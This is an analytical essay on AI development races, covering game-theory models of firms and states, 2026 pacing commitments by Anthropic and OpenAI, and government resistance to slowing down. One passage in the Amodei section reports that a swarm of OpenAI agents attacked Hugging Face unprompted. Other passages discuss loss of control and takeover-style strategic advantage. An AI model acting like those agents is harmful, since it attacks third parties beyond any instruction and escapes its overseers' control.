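If the frontier is already far beyond what safety research can handle, profit-seeking firms would keep racing, even if they could have slowed down together had they started earlier. When both firms pause above the threshold, their profits stop growing and the hazard continues. At a hazard of 0.07, racing is worth 8.3. Pausing is worth 8.9 if safety needs one year to catch up and 8.1 if it needs two, so the firms would wait one year but not two.

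The most profitable deal for the companies may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm's own progress is lucrative enough, two firms can both earn more by taking turns racing above the threshold than by pacing along it. The public would have reason to prefer pacing, even though it earns the firms less, because the public bears most of the damage from a catastrophe.

### The gap between internal and released models

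The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, firms use AI models internally before releasing them. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between building a capability and releasing it, and a rival sees the capability only when it is released.

When rivals take time to respond, a firm that abandons a shared slowdown can race alone until they do. If the safe speed is half of full speed and the rival takes a year to respond, the firm builds a lead equal to half a year of racing at full speed. The rival then races too, but it can't catch up because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

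In the example, the firms cannot sustain pacing at a hazard below 0.05, however short the lag. They can sustain it with a lag of up to about one year at a hazard of 0.055, about two years at 0.06, and nearly five years at 0.07. At 0.10 or above, they can sustain it with any lag, because the danger alone deters them from racing. The limits in years depend on the example's slow profit growth. AI companies' revenue has grown many times faster, so the lags they could tolerate may be much shorter.

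*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. The pause keeps those models away from people who might misuse them, but it also means that rivals learn later how far Anthropic has got. Unless Anthropic shows its internal progress in some other way, its caution about releases could make rivals less willing to slow down.

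Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag. These are outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls them the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable and compares them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to do the same. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators all the access that employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

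In the model, a company holds back because its rival can respond, so even giving an evaluator full access would not be enough unless the rival learned what the evaluator had seen. Amodei wants evaluators to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether AI models behave as intended. An evaluator could do all of this well without telling OpenAI how capable Anthropic's next model is.

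### What the companies promised and did in 2026

The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February applied regardless of what its rivals did. A company that expected its rivals to race would keep such a promise only if it thought the hazard was high enough to justify slowing down alone. It could offer to slow down if its rivals did, even if it thought the hazard was lower. The legal and security publication Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer that expects to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier do so "in a verifiable manner". A firm in the middle region of the model would make the same offer.

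In July, employees of frontier companies published a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) records 1,134 signatories as of 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. By mid-September the number had reached 1,386. The letter is evidence that many insiders take the risk seriously, but it committed no company to anything.

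Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September and gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. He proposed embedded evaluators, then common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. In the model's terms, he was claiming that the frontier was still close enough to the threshold for waiting to be worthwhile.

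Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. Like conditional offers, endorsements are little evidence that a firm would slow down, because even a firm that intends to race would like its rival to do so.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, at what the company called a "real competitive cost". That cost makes the pause stronger evidence of willingness to slow down than an endorsement would be. But OpenAI's own agents had just caused serious incidents, which gave it reasons to pause regardless of what its rivals were doing.

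Amodei later wrote that the White House Accord of 29 September advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Those steps could help sustain pacing if they give rivals a better view of each other's internal models. But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could comply fully and still race.

### The announcements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop AI development, but wants to slow down at what he thinks is the most dangerous stage. Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks already mentioned in its prospectus. Pretraining is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from large amounts of data. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期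 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will wait longer if security and alignment are not good enough by January. It has also moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as he writes in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up half of it. But six weeks is short compared with what safety might require. Amodei spoke of a year or two, and Gan's common rule adds more than four years. Gan also estimates that one laboratory's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

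Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model before Anthropic uses it to build the next. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

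Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. How much this would slow a company depends on how fast AI can build its successor. If AI alone could do it in 30 days, a 60-day wait would mean a new generation every 90 days, a third of the original pace. If each generation takes six months, the same wait would stretch that to eight months at most, and probably less, since people and older models could work on the successor in the meantime. The rule would matter most if AI research became almost fully automatic, which Amodei is trying to prevent. Anthropic's own 14-day wait may change little at today's pace.

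The waiting period is one of five principles he proposes for legislation. The others would require companies to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, submit to outside testing and audits, let evaluators work inside the company, and meet stricter safety standards as their models become more capable. A regulator could block a company from training or releasing a model that fell short of those standards. Under such a law, companies would no longer need to threaten each other with a race, because the regulator would punish any company that broke it.

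OpenAI replied a few hours later with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each level, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. As with Fudenberg and Koh's threshold, frontier capability would wait until safety caught up. OpenAI also complained that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, which is the problem the lag creates.

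OpenAI proposes measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. It will publish its own scores over time even though rivals could learn from them. Publishing them could reduce the lag more directly than relying on evaluators who keep their findings private. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the scores come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

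Diario TI also points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would verify it, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. In OpenAI's plan the laboratories would agree on the limits, whereas Amodei wants a law. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, described a similar range of schemes. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the stronger ones, they agree to pause together, share a single auditor, or face a legal duty to pause when tests find dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's plan is close to the agreement among developers, but so far it has no shared auditor.

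### Can outsiders tell pacing from racing?

The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It accepts that the schedule probably changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but says that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research under the 14-day rule. Safety research is hard to separate from other research, because a better way to make a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

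A delay in pretraining may not slow capability by the same amount either. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have finished pretraining some models and be ready to spend its time and compute on the later stages of training. Smaller-scale research has also continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged this will make up for part of the delay. The model gives each firm a single speed, but a real company has many projects and can slow one while it speeds up another. Another commenter replies that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower after such a public statement. That is a reasonable point against outright fraud, but a whistleblower would not expose a company that kept its promise on pretraining and worked harder on something else.

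Sceptics also note that the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Anthropic and OpenAI both say they meant to slow such work, not stop it. The releases are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because a model released in November mostly reflects work from earlier months. A slowdown in the autumn would show up in the 2027 releases, as would a race that the companies had concealed.

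It is therefore hard to say which region of the model the companies are in. A leader may slow down alone because it believes the hazard is high enough to justify doing so against any rival, or because it believes the hazard is moderate and hopes its rivals will join in. It may also want to protect its weights from theft, a reason outside the model. The rivals' next moves would be more informative. If they slowed down after seeing Anthropic do so, and sped up again when it did, they would be behaving like the firms that Fudenberg and Koh describe. One delay and one response cannot show that pattern, especially when incidents and the prospect of new laws were pushing all the companies towards caution at the same time.

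The model also assumes that the hazard is the same whoever leads, but a company may think itself safer than its rivals, and this belief may matter a great deal. RogerDearnaley, another commenter under the post, gives an example in which AI turns out well with a probability of about 80 per cent if Anthropic develops it quickly and 60 per cent if someone else does. For a company that believes this, falling behind adds 20 percentage points of risk, so fear of catastrophe becomes a reason to stay in front. If each company believes this about itself, they may all keep racing at a level of danger that would make the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model stop.

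### Who gains from a slower pace?

Critics of a slowdown suspect that the leading companies want protection from competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among those who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. This concern applies even if the danger is real, because a common limit on the pace of development preserves the companies' existing ranking, and a firm that already sells a frontier model can spread the cost of audits over far more revenue than a newcomer. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small developers until they become serious rivals.

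A company may be willing to slow down along with its rivals in order to protect its profits, so its willingness does not prove that it fears a catastrophe. If each new generation of models forced companies to spend more and cut prices until all of them earned less, they would want a slower pace even if AI were perfectly safe, just as members of a cartel want to limit output. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't show how much of the companies' enthusiasm for a joint slowdown comes from this motive, because it assumes that joint progress raises both firms' profits. Under that assumption, firms would slow down together only if they feared a catastrophe.

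Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing not to compete, and it may also stop useful agreements. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from joint safety testing and sharing information, even when the benefit is clear. A coordinated pause is harder to defend than either, since rivals would be agreeing to hold back their most profitable products. A March 2026 Lawfare article proposed that American regulators announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Courts condemn some other agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits.

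In principle, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can restrain themselves without an agreement, since each watches the other and decides for itself. American collusion law mainly covers agreements. But firms can watch each other only if they reveal their internal progress, and exchanging that information with a competitor can itself draw antitrust scrutiny. Publishing it, as OpenAI plans to do with its perplexity scores, is probably safer legally, though it helps every competitor.

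Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need the government's support. The Trump administration opposes slowing the industry and has little desire to provide that support. A law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a regulator rather than making a deal with each other. But an American law could not directly bind developers in China, whose models Amodei believes are rarely more than six to twelve months behind.

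## Is racing in a state's own interest?

President Trump rejected the companies' calls for a slower pace within two days of Amodei's first essay. He told reporters that the warnings were exaggerated, and later posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Both men assume that the United States does best by racing. They are right if the prize for coming first is large and the danger is small, but a country can lose more by hurrying than by coming second if the danger is large enough.

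### What governments hope to win

American officials expect the leading country in AI to gain military, economic and rule-setting power. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House predicted that the country with the biggest AI industry would set the world's AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the plan and several officials who make similar claims. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the armed forces to put AI into various systems, saying that "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals people intend.

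The economic gain from coming first is smaller than the total value of AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the policy institute RAND, cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Much of that would go to people and companies that use AI, wherever they live. A country has an economic reason to race only for the part it would lose by coming second.

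The military gain is easier to see. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on the rivalry with China, gives the example of the company's Mythos model, which can find and combine software flaws on its own. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure while nobody else had it. But defenders can use the same ability. Firefox's developers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. China's advantage would probably have shrunk once American companies had a similar model and time to use it.

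China's official programmes point to broader aims than being first to superintelligence. Anthropic describes the AI+ Initiative as Beijing's effort to build advanced AI into the economy and the state. Beijing has also spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips. Chinese military strategists hope that "intelligentization" (adding AI throughout the armed forces) will let them catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it. Anthropic wants tighter limits on its Chinese rivals, so it has a reason to stress the threat. But even on its account, China could pursue all these aims with models some months behind the frontier.

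### Is there a race at all?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think "race" is the wrong word because AI development has no end point like the Moon landing. To win for good, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. Otherwise the leader gains only a temporary advantage, because its methods leak to its rivals. A commercial lead may not last either, since customers can switch between models quite easily.

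A contest without a finish line can still make people hurry. Anthropic also rejects the image of a finish line, yet it wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. A government that expects a crisis over Taiwan might value even six months of military advantage. Arbel and Tokson give good reasons to think the prize is smaller than politicians claim, but they don't show that there is no prize. Its size matters a great deal in the models below, where a smaller prize makes restraint easier.

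Rendall and colleagues also argue that talk of a race can start one. When a country speeds up to protect itself, its rival may see this as preparation for an attack and speed up too, which leaves both less secure. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

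American rhetoric can't explain everything China has done. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the United States restricted chip exports. Both governments also act like rivals. Three successive American administrations have limited China's access to advanced chips, and the Chinese military is buying AI systems from Chinese companies.

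But these policies would also make sense in a general contest over technology, not only in a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Abraham and colleagues report some evidence that the United States concentrates on building frontier models while China concentrates on spreading their use. The two countries may therefore be competing hard, but for different goals. That could change if Chinese leaders came to believe that the United States was seeking a weapon they could not counter. American officials who speak of "global dominance" give them some reason to believe this.

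### How companies and governments push each other

Companies use the rivalry with China to argue for quite different policies. Arbel and Tokson report that in 2025 industry lobbyists cited it in support of a ten-year ban on US state AI laws, and that advertisements for the ban warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Anthropic cites the rivalry when asking the US government to tighten chip controls and to stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

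Anthropic also argues that competition between states makes companies less careful. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies will feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety checks, and governments will hesitate to regulate them. A larger lead would relieve that pressure, as it does in the *Racing to the Precipice* model. It would also benefit Anthropic, which would face weaker competitors.

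According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei thinks that if companies slow down by more than the American lead, Chinese projects could move ahead and seriously endanger national security. He thinks tighter chip controls and better protection against theft could widen the lead over the next three to five years. But even a year's delay might not improve safety much, since the risk in Gan's scenario was still 47 per cent after a 12-month delay. Slowing down for safety would also use up the lead, and Trump and Johnson talk only of keeping it.

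Companies and officials each expect the other to act. Sam Altman said that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, but that companies would need the government's help with international coordination, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Johnson wants the companies to lead in making AI safer. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. According to WYSO, he also told them to stop pretending they needed permission and suggested that they feared lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, but that would not stop its rivals, which is why the companies say they want coordination.

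The government also depends on the companies' investors. Kumari cites a White House estimate that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's compute, and private companies paid for most of the recent growth. AP reported that American share prices slipped when Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, because investors thought demand for chips and building materials might fall. A government that counts on this investment to stay ahead of China has a reason to discourage talk of a slowdown. Companies can then point to the government's attitude to explain why they have to keep going.

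### How the believed risk changes the game

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development of AGI. One country is certain to develop it first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. When either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of *c* from misuse, loss of control or war.

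Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma.

Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2, and that a careful country has a 25 per cent chance of beating a rival that accelerates. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.25 × 8, or 2. Suppose also that a catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 20. The table shows one country's payoffs when it believes that acceleration by anyone brings a 5 or 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, so *c* is 1 or 3.

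| What the two countries do | Payoff at 5% risk | Payoff at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both develop carefully | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, its rival doesn't | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Its rival accelerates, it doesn't | 3 | 1 |

The two columns assume the same technology and differ only in the government's estimate. If the estimate is 5 per cent, the country does better to accelerate whether its rival is careful (7 against 6) or accelerates (5 against 3). At 15 per cent, it does better to be careful if its rival is careful (6 against 5), but it still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates (3 against 1). The best response to a careful rival changes at 10 per cent.

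Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs. If one government believes the 5 per cent figure, it will accelerate whatever the other does, and a government that believes the 15 per cent figure will follow it. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race between these two countries. The risk at which the trust dilemma begins also depends on the prize. If coming second were worth 6 instead of 2, because the leader's methods spread quickly, it would begin at 5 per cent. Arbel and Tokson's doubts about the prize therefore make mutual restraint more plausible, even for someone who is not especially worried about catastrophe.

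As in the earlier table for two companies, a country never benefits from being careful alone, partly because the example assumes that both suffer the loss once either accelerates, even if the careful country finishes first. That assumption may be reasonable for the danger of war, which a rushed programme can provoke before anyone finishes, but it is less reasonable for the danger of losing control of the finished system. If the loss occurred only when an accelerating country won, the example would become a trust dilemma at about 13 per cent, and above 40 per cent each country would be careful whatever its rival did.

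Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until someone develops AGI. In one example, AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and if either country accelerates, both do so from then on. The country that accelerates first therefore has a head start of only one round. If speed brings no extra income before AGI arrives, careful development can hold as long as the countries believe the risk is above 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when they choose only once. If AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the next round, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. Both results require each country to see what the other did in the last round. In practice, income also discourages restraint, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models.

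### The argument that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs someone would need to favour a race to superintelligence. One is that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. AI would have to improve too suddenly for rivals to keep up and also overcome their nuclear deterrents. Another belief is that governments understand that the winner would gain this advantage and act rationally to protect their own survival.

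Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes this should also expect the danger of a war over the project and of a ruinous loss of control. The sudden improvement that gives the winner its advantage would make losing control more likely, because developers would have little time to work out how to prevent it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge of the superintelligence would have the same overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory might end the democracy it was meant to protect.

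From this they conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if neither builds superintelligence, 2 if only it builds one, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival builds one. The gap between 10 and 2 reflects how dangerous they think even an uncontested project would be.

Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that states want only security. A state that only wants to survive gains little from building a superintelligence when nobody else will. A state that wants to dominate may think dominance is worth a 10 per cent chance of disaster, in which case it is in a prisoner's dilemma. The White House describes its goal as "global dominance" in AI. This may be a slogan for commercial success, but it suggests that the US government probably would not stop if China did. The people who decide may also give less weight to the danger to democracy, because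 they might expect to hold the power themselves.

Even a purely defensive state may race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is close to building superintelligence and believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. The United States goes ahead because it sees a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome if it continues and a 20 per cent chance if it stops. It would stop only if it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument about danger and still favour racing because they don't trust the other side.

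In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more optimistic reason to race. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to get safety right, and could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this would work only if China let the United States reach that position without going to war, and then gave in to it. Washington would also have to treat safety as an important goal once ahead, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

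Many people who want the United States to stay ahead don't hold the beliefs that Katzke and Futerman criticise. They may expect a lead to bring better weapons, a stronger economy and some influence over technical standards, even without a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this was the dominant view in American politics in 2024, and they don't object to it. Their argument is strongest against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. It is a much weaker reason to slow ordinary frontier development, although companies may reach superintelligence through that development.

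### When would a state pause alone?

Roussel and colleagues consider a case that the other two models leave out, in which a catastrophe is so much worse than losing that a state pauses even while its rival races. In their model, each state values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe at −*C*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything, and a state with a *C* of 0 considers catastrophe no worse than defeat.

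Who wins also depends on the capability gap, *Δ*, which measures how far one state is ahead, and on *σ*, which Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty. The larger *σ* is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins. A state that races cuts corners, so its AI is safe with a probability *s* of only 0.85, while a state that pauses is slower but its AI is completely safe. If two states are level and *σ* is 0.1, racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

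Each state has two thresholds for *C*. Let *r* be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let *k* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*, the advantage a state gets from cutting corners. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too once *C* exceeds

*W* × *r* × (1 − exp(−*k*))/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If the rival races, it does better to pause only once *C* exceeds

*s* × *W* × *r* × (exp(*k*) − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

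For two states that are level, these formulas give the following boundaries. Between the two values, the states are in a trust dilemma.

| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps some benefit (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Speed matters less (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

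A *C* of 1.6 means the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 1.6 times as large as the drop from victory to defeat, which is not an extreme view. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than Chinese dominance would choose a much higher number and might want to pause regardless of what China did.

A gap between the states makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1 and the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. The leader still wins 62 per cent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races, so once *C* exceeds about 1.4 it pauses whatever the laggard does. But the laggard joins the pause only if *C* is above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Anthropic's plan to widen the American lead with chip controls could therefore make the United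 States more willing to slow down, but China less willing to do the same.

The model makes a pause look more attractive than a real moratorium would be, because when both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, without any risk. That is closer to perfectly safe pacing than to a ban, under which nobody would get the benefits. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, use "restraint" to mean that nobody builds the system. The label for *σ* is also misleading, because Roussel and colleagues say it covers doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins. A government that doubted the technology would work might see less point in racing, or less danger in it, and the model doesn't show which.

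Roussel and colleagues also made a judgment in setting the risk at 15 per cent, which they base on surveys of AI researchers. At 5 per cent, with level states, *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, the boundaries would be 2.9 and 5.2 instead of 1.6 and 8.9. The upper boundary falls because, in this model, a state that cuts fewer corners also gains less speed, so a careful rival has a better chance of beating it. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That is a reason to check the assumptions, though the algebra is correct.

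### Which beliefs are in dispute?

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful, which would move them towards a pause. They cite public letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and President Biden's executive order of the same year. But Trump revoked that order when he returned to office, and AP reports that he took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own. The polls and letters are better evidence of what voters and researchers think than of the views of the people who would have to agree to a pause.

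Researchers disagree about the risk. In a survey of more than 2,700 of them cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the example from Abraham and colleagues' model, 10 per cent is also the point at which the game changes, so experts with the same view of the prize could disagree about which game the states are in. However, the survey asked about AI in general, while a government choosing between racing and pacing needs to know how much danger speed adds. A sceptic could accept a high overall risk and still think that slowing down would barely reduce it.

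How bad defeat would be depends partly on values. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Someone who sincerely ranks those outcomes that way has a *C* of zero or less, and better forecasts of the risk would not change their mind. The size of the winner's military advantage is more open to evidence. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. If he is right, the loser of an AI race could still deter an attack, and a *W* close to 1 is too high.

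All three models also treat a state as a single actor with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party facing elections every four years may make choices that don't serve the country's long-term interests. In September 2026 Trump faced midterm elections with many voters opposed to new data centres and worried about their jobs, while investors were nervous about a slowdown. Neither group's main concern was whether the United States and China would both be safer if they held back. A politician can therefore have good reasons to race when the country does not, or can slow down for reasons that have little to do with the risk of catastrophe.

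## Why do rival states not bargain their way to a slower pace?

Domestic politics can explain why a government races when its country would gain from holding back. But two governments that both want a slower pace may still fail to arrange one, even though they can use embassies, summits and treaties to do so. Political scientists have long asked why states similarly fail to bargain their way out of wars.

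### The bargaining range

Fearon gave the standard answer in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, such as a province. State A has a 0.6 probability of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A (0.6 − 0.1) and 0.3 to B (0.4 − 0.1). A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.5, and B prefers any that gives it more than 0.3, which leaves less than 0.7 for A. Both states therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war.

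This interval, the bargaining range, is as wide as the two sides' costs of war added together, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. Fearon assumes that governments don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they count the costs of war as their own.

The same arithmetic applies to a race if both sides lose something by racing. Suppose racing would give A 0.6 of the benefits of AI and B 0.4, but each would lose 0.1 in money and danger. A would end up with 0.5 and B with 0.3, so both would prefer a slower pace with any split that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7. But if B expects racing to bring it a net gain of 0.15 on top of its 0.4 share, it will want at least 0.55. That leaves A with at most 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 it can get by racing, so no split satisfies both.

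Some prominent Chinese advisers seem to think that racing, or at least rapid development, is beneficial. At a forum in Hong Kong held after Amodei and Altman published their November essays, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace rather than powerful people with vested interests. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, and neither man speaks for the government. But if Chinese leaders agree with them, and American leaders agree with Trump, neither government thinks it would gain from a deal to slow down. The explanations below apply to governments that think they would gain from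 slowing down.

Fearon argues that rival governments may fail to reach a settlement because they hide information from each other, cannot keep their promises, or want a prize that cannot be divided.

### Hidden strength

Suppose A has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 0.85, while B still believes it is 0.6. A now demands at least 0.75, but B will concede no more than 0.7. No settlement is acceptable to both when their estimates differ by more than the combined costs, which are 0.2 here.

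A state with a secret weapon could tell its rival about it. But a state without one would make the same claim to get better terms, so the rival has no reason to believe it. Proving the claim might convince the rival, but it can also destroy the advantage. If a state used an AI model to find flaws in its rival's software and then revealed them to prove its strength, the rival would fix them.

In an AI race, a state that is behind may exaggerate its progress so that the leader takes it seriously, while the leader may understate its own so that its rival doesn't speed up. Governments may also mislead each other about their resolve, meaning how much they would bear before conceding.

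Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they keep disagreeing, at least one must be keeping information secret. His argument is more plausible for estimates of an army's strength than for estimates of AI's danger. Two governments could share everything they know about AI and still disagree about how dangerous it is, as researchers do.

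Robert Powell pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that secrets about strength explain long conflicts poorly, because years of fighting show each side how strong the other is. An AI race may be different, since each new generation of models gives the developers something new to hide.

### A prize that cannot be divided

Two rival states can't both hold a decisive strategic advantage, just as two claimants can't share a throne. Fearon doubted that such indivisible prizes explain many wars, because states can usually compensate each other in some other way or take turns.

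Powell objects that even if two states can't divide the prize, they could draw lots for it with the same odds as a war. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, A would value the draw at 0.6 and B would value it at 0.4, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 for going to war. States don't do this because the loser could still go to war afterwards, so the real obstacle is that neither can commit to accepting the result.

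Much of what countries want from AI is easy to divide, including income, medical advances and access to the best models. Control over a superintelligence is much harder to share. The United States and China could in principle draw lots for the right to build one, but few people would expect the loser to let the winner go ahead.

### When power is about to shift

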